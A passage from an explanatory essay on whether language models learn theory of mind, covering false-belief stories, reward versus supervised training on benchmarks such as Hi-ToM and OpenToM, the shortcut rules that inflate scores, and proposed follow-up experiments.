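where p is the probability it gave to each word wₜ after reading the words before it. (Real models predict pieces of words, which makes no difference here.) Suppose the model has read the story of the woman whose husband moved her keys, as far as "She came down and looked on the hall". If the model gives "table" a probability of 0.2, its error on that word is 1.61. If it has kept track of what she saw and gives "table" 0.8, the error is only 0.22.

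Text also explains behaviour in a way that video does not. "She went back to the hall because she thought her keys were there" gives a goal, a belief and an action in one sentence. The robot that watched her pick up a pair of gloves had to guess all three. Stories are full of lies, misunderstandings and plans that nobody carries out, and writers probably mention beliefs more often when the beliefs are wrong. These examples are useful because knowing where things are isn't enough to predict what someone with a false belief will do.

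This training has a weakness because stories follow conventions. When a character leaves the room and someone moves an object, the character will usually turn out to have a false belief. A model can learn to answer with the object's first location, which is a behaviour rule for text. Small changes to the story reveal when a model is using this rule. If Anne's box is made of glass, Sally can see the marble when she comes back and has no reason to look in the basket.

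Early debates about language models were about how to tell an inference from a convention, a question that remains open. In 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that mindreading may have emerged spontaneously in these models, and Tomer Ullman replied that they failed when he made trivial changes to the tests. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a range of tests. By then GPT-4 could handle standard false-belief stories but did much worse when beliefs were nested inside one another. Those models are long out of date, and their scores don't show what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

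### Rewarding correct answers

Nested beliefs are classified by order. "Where does Ann think the keys are?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the keys are?" is second-order. Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, has questions up to the fourth order. A program generates its stories from templates in which five characters enter rooms, move an object between containers and leave.

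Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, on 3,200 questions. Some were in the style of Hi-ToM, up to the third order, and the rest came from another benchmark, ExploreToM. The training worked as follows:

1. The model reads a story and a question and writes 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
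2. A response in the right format gets 1 point, plus 2 for a correct answer or minus 2 for a wrong one. A badly formatted response gets −3.
3. The training procedure compares each response with the average of the 16. It makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all are in the right format, the correct ones get 3 points each and the others get −1. The average is 0, so the model shifts towards whatever reasoning led to the 4 correct answers, although nobody marks the reasoning itself.

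One version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) rose from 40.7% to 84.5% on Hi-ToM. Lu and colleagues also trained the same model by plain supervision, giving it the correct answers and no reasoning, and it reached 86.5%. Supervision did at least as well as reward on Hi-ToM at every size they tried. However, supervision reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, whereas reward left scores unchanged. The supervised models had perhaps learned to answer every question immediately, without working it out.

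The smaller models also stopped writing out their reasoning when trained with rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". A model that gets most of the answers right without writing down what anyone believes is either tracking those beliefs silently or answering questions that don't require tracking them.

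The larger model kept its reasoning, and Lu and colleagues tested the quality of that reasoning by giving it to another model, GPT-4o-mini. On fourth-order questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 30.5% alone, 91.8% with the reasoning, and 77.3% with the reasoning minus its last sentence, which often contained the answer. This is the study's best sign that reward taught something reusable. But earlier sentences could also have given the answer away, and a careful record of who left when would help GPT-4o-mini whether it used a shortcut or an inference.

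### When the hardest questions become the easiest

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, asked whether the improvement carries over to other tests. They also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers. After the model trained on Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders, its score on that benchmark rose from 44.4% to 82.9%. Its score on OpenToM, a set of stories written by a language model, went from 59.2% to 59.9%. The Qwen model had not trained on OpenToM. They tried seven combinations of training sets, and the final OpenToM scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%.

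The improvement didn't even carry over to a new kind of question about the same conversations. Training on yes-or-no questions raised the model's score on those questions from 27% to 91.5%, but its score on listing the characters who knew something fell from 43% to 40.9%. A model that had learned to keep track of who knows what should have been able to answer both kinds of question.

The scores for each order are more revealing still.

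| Question | Before training | After training on orders 1–3 | After training on order 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 65.8% | 73.3% | 35.0% |
| Second-order | 48.3% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Third-order | 29.2% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fourth-order | 34.2% | 94.2% | 85.8% |

A fourth-order question asks what Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks. To answer it by reasoning, the model has to work out what each of them could know about the next. If it gets a single step right 73.3% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it should get all four right about

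0.733⁴ ≈ 29%

of the time. Mistakes are not really independent, and two of them may cancel out, so this is only a rough guide. But it is very hard to see how someone who reasons step by step could do better on four steps than on one. The last column is stranger still. Practice on the most complicated questions nearly halved the score on the simplest, as if a student had learned long division and forgotten how to subtract.

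A rule that happens to fit fourth-order questions better would explain both results. Zhong and colleagues found that one such rule is to answer with the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves. This takes no account of anyone else in the chain, yet it gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. They also give an example of a trained model's reasoning that only looks like a proper inference. The model works out where Jack thinks some beans are from what he saw, then gives that location as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are, without considering Nathan or Emma.

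Nobody has shown that Sarangi and Salam's model used this particular rule. But the same odd pattern appears in Lu and colleagues' results, where four of the five rewarded models did better on new fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole. Lu and colleagues took the fourth-order scores as a sign that the models had generalised, but the shortcut makes that interpretation much less convincing.

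### Cleaner questions

Zhong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in eight benchmarks. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules, tried each rule on questions it had not seen, and flagged any rule that beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, revealed which answer was correct. Four of the eight benchmarks failed, including every one that Lu and colleagues or Sarangi and Salam had trained on. Questions about where someone thinks an object is were the most vulnerable to shortcuts. Questions about intentions and attitudes were less vulnerable, probably because the answer isn't simply one of the places that the story mentions.

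The table shows how training affected 7-billion-parameter models. The first row comes from Lu and colleagues and the rest from Zhong and colleagues, who found shortcuts in Hi-ToM and ExploreToM but not in OpenToM or the conversation dataset ToMATO.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | Supervised on answers | Rewarded, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM style and ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 41% | 87% | 85% |
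| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 44% | 34% | 35% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| OpenToM, first-order only | OpenToM, second-order | 46% | 65% | 74% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 68% | 57% | 70% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62% | 64% | 71% |

With clean questions, rewarding correct answers worked better than supervised training, most clearly on tests that differed from the training data. The model also needed to reason before answering. When Zhong and colleagues rewarded it for answering straight away, it reached only 79% on OpenToM. On ExploreToM, where shortcuts can replace reasoning, answering straight away worked slightly better than the other methods. This fits the collapse of reasoning in Lu and colleagues' smaller models.

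Zhong and colleagues also changed the stories just enough to change the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The rewarded model's score on OpenToM fell from 89% to 81%, and the supervised model's fell from 83% to 66%. So the rewarded model's answers depended more on the words that determine the correct answer.

The evidence that reward taught a general ability is modest. The largest gain on another benchmark was 9 points on ExploreToM, which also has shortcuts. The gain on ToMATO was only about 3 points. Sarangi and Salam raised their untrained model's score on OpenToM by about 4 points just by prompting it to reason before answering. The clearest result is the transfer from first-order to second-order questions, but it was shown only within one set of stories.

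These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Models rewarded for answering questions that can be solved with shortcuts mostly learn the shortcuts, while better questions teach them something that transfers a little further. All three studies used small models, and Sarangi and Salam limit their conclusion to small models. Larger models might find shortcuts just as quickly, or they might need them less because they already know more about people.

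### Separating the text from the reward

None of this tests whether reward alone is enough. Before they were rewarded, the models had already been trained on a vast amount of text, including many explanations of what people thought and why. The reward only had to make some of their existing responses more common. A network without that training would produce random strings. All 16 of its responses would be equally bad, so comparing each one's reward with the average would give it nothing to learn from. The novice that never reached the goal in Ndousse and colleagues' key-and-door example had the same problem.

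The reward also differs from task reward because the model receives it for correctly answering questions about beliefs. This makes it a label in the form of a score, but it gives less information than an ordinary label. If there are 15 possible containers, telling the model that its answer is wrong leaves 14 possibilities, whereas a label identifies the right one. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is not about direct rewards of this kind, so the results of this training would not be evidence for or against it.

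An experiment could measure how much the words for mental states in the training text contribute. The designer would train one model on text without any sentences containing words like "think", "know" or "want", a second on text missing the same number of sentences about something else, such as the weather, and a third on the full text. All three would then get the same reward for the same questions. This comparison would roughly match the one between the two groups of Nicaraguan signers, without the differences in age and company. The first model would still have read stories about people looking for things in the wrong place, so if it learned as fast as the others, the stories would matter more than the words for mental states.

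The test should also require the model to act on its inferences, because an agent that works with people will have to. The model that could answer yes or no but not make a list shows that success in one format is weak evidence of success in another. The designer could describe the food contest in words, with windows, curtains and a rival that sometimes doesn't see the food being moved, and let the model choose what to do. For each scene, the designer would separately ask where the rival thinks the food is. A model that answers correctly but then walks into the rival has learned to describe the rival's beliefs without learning to use them when choosing an action.
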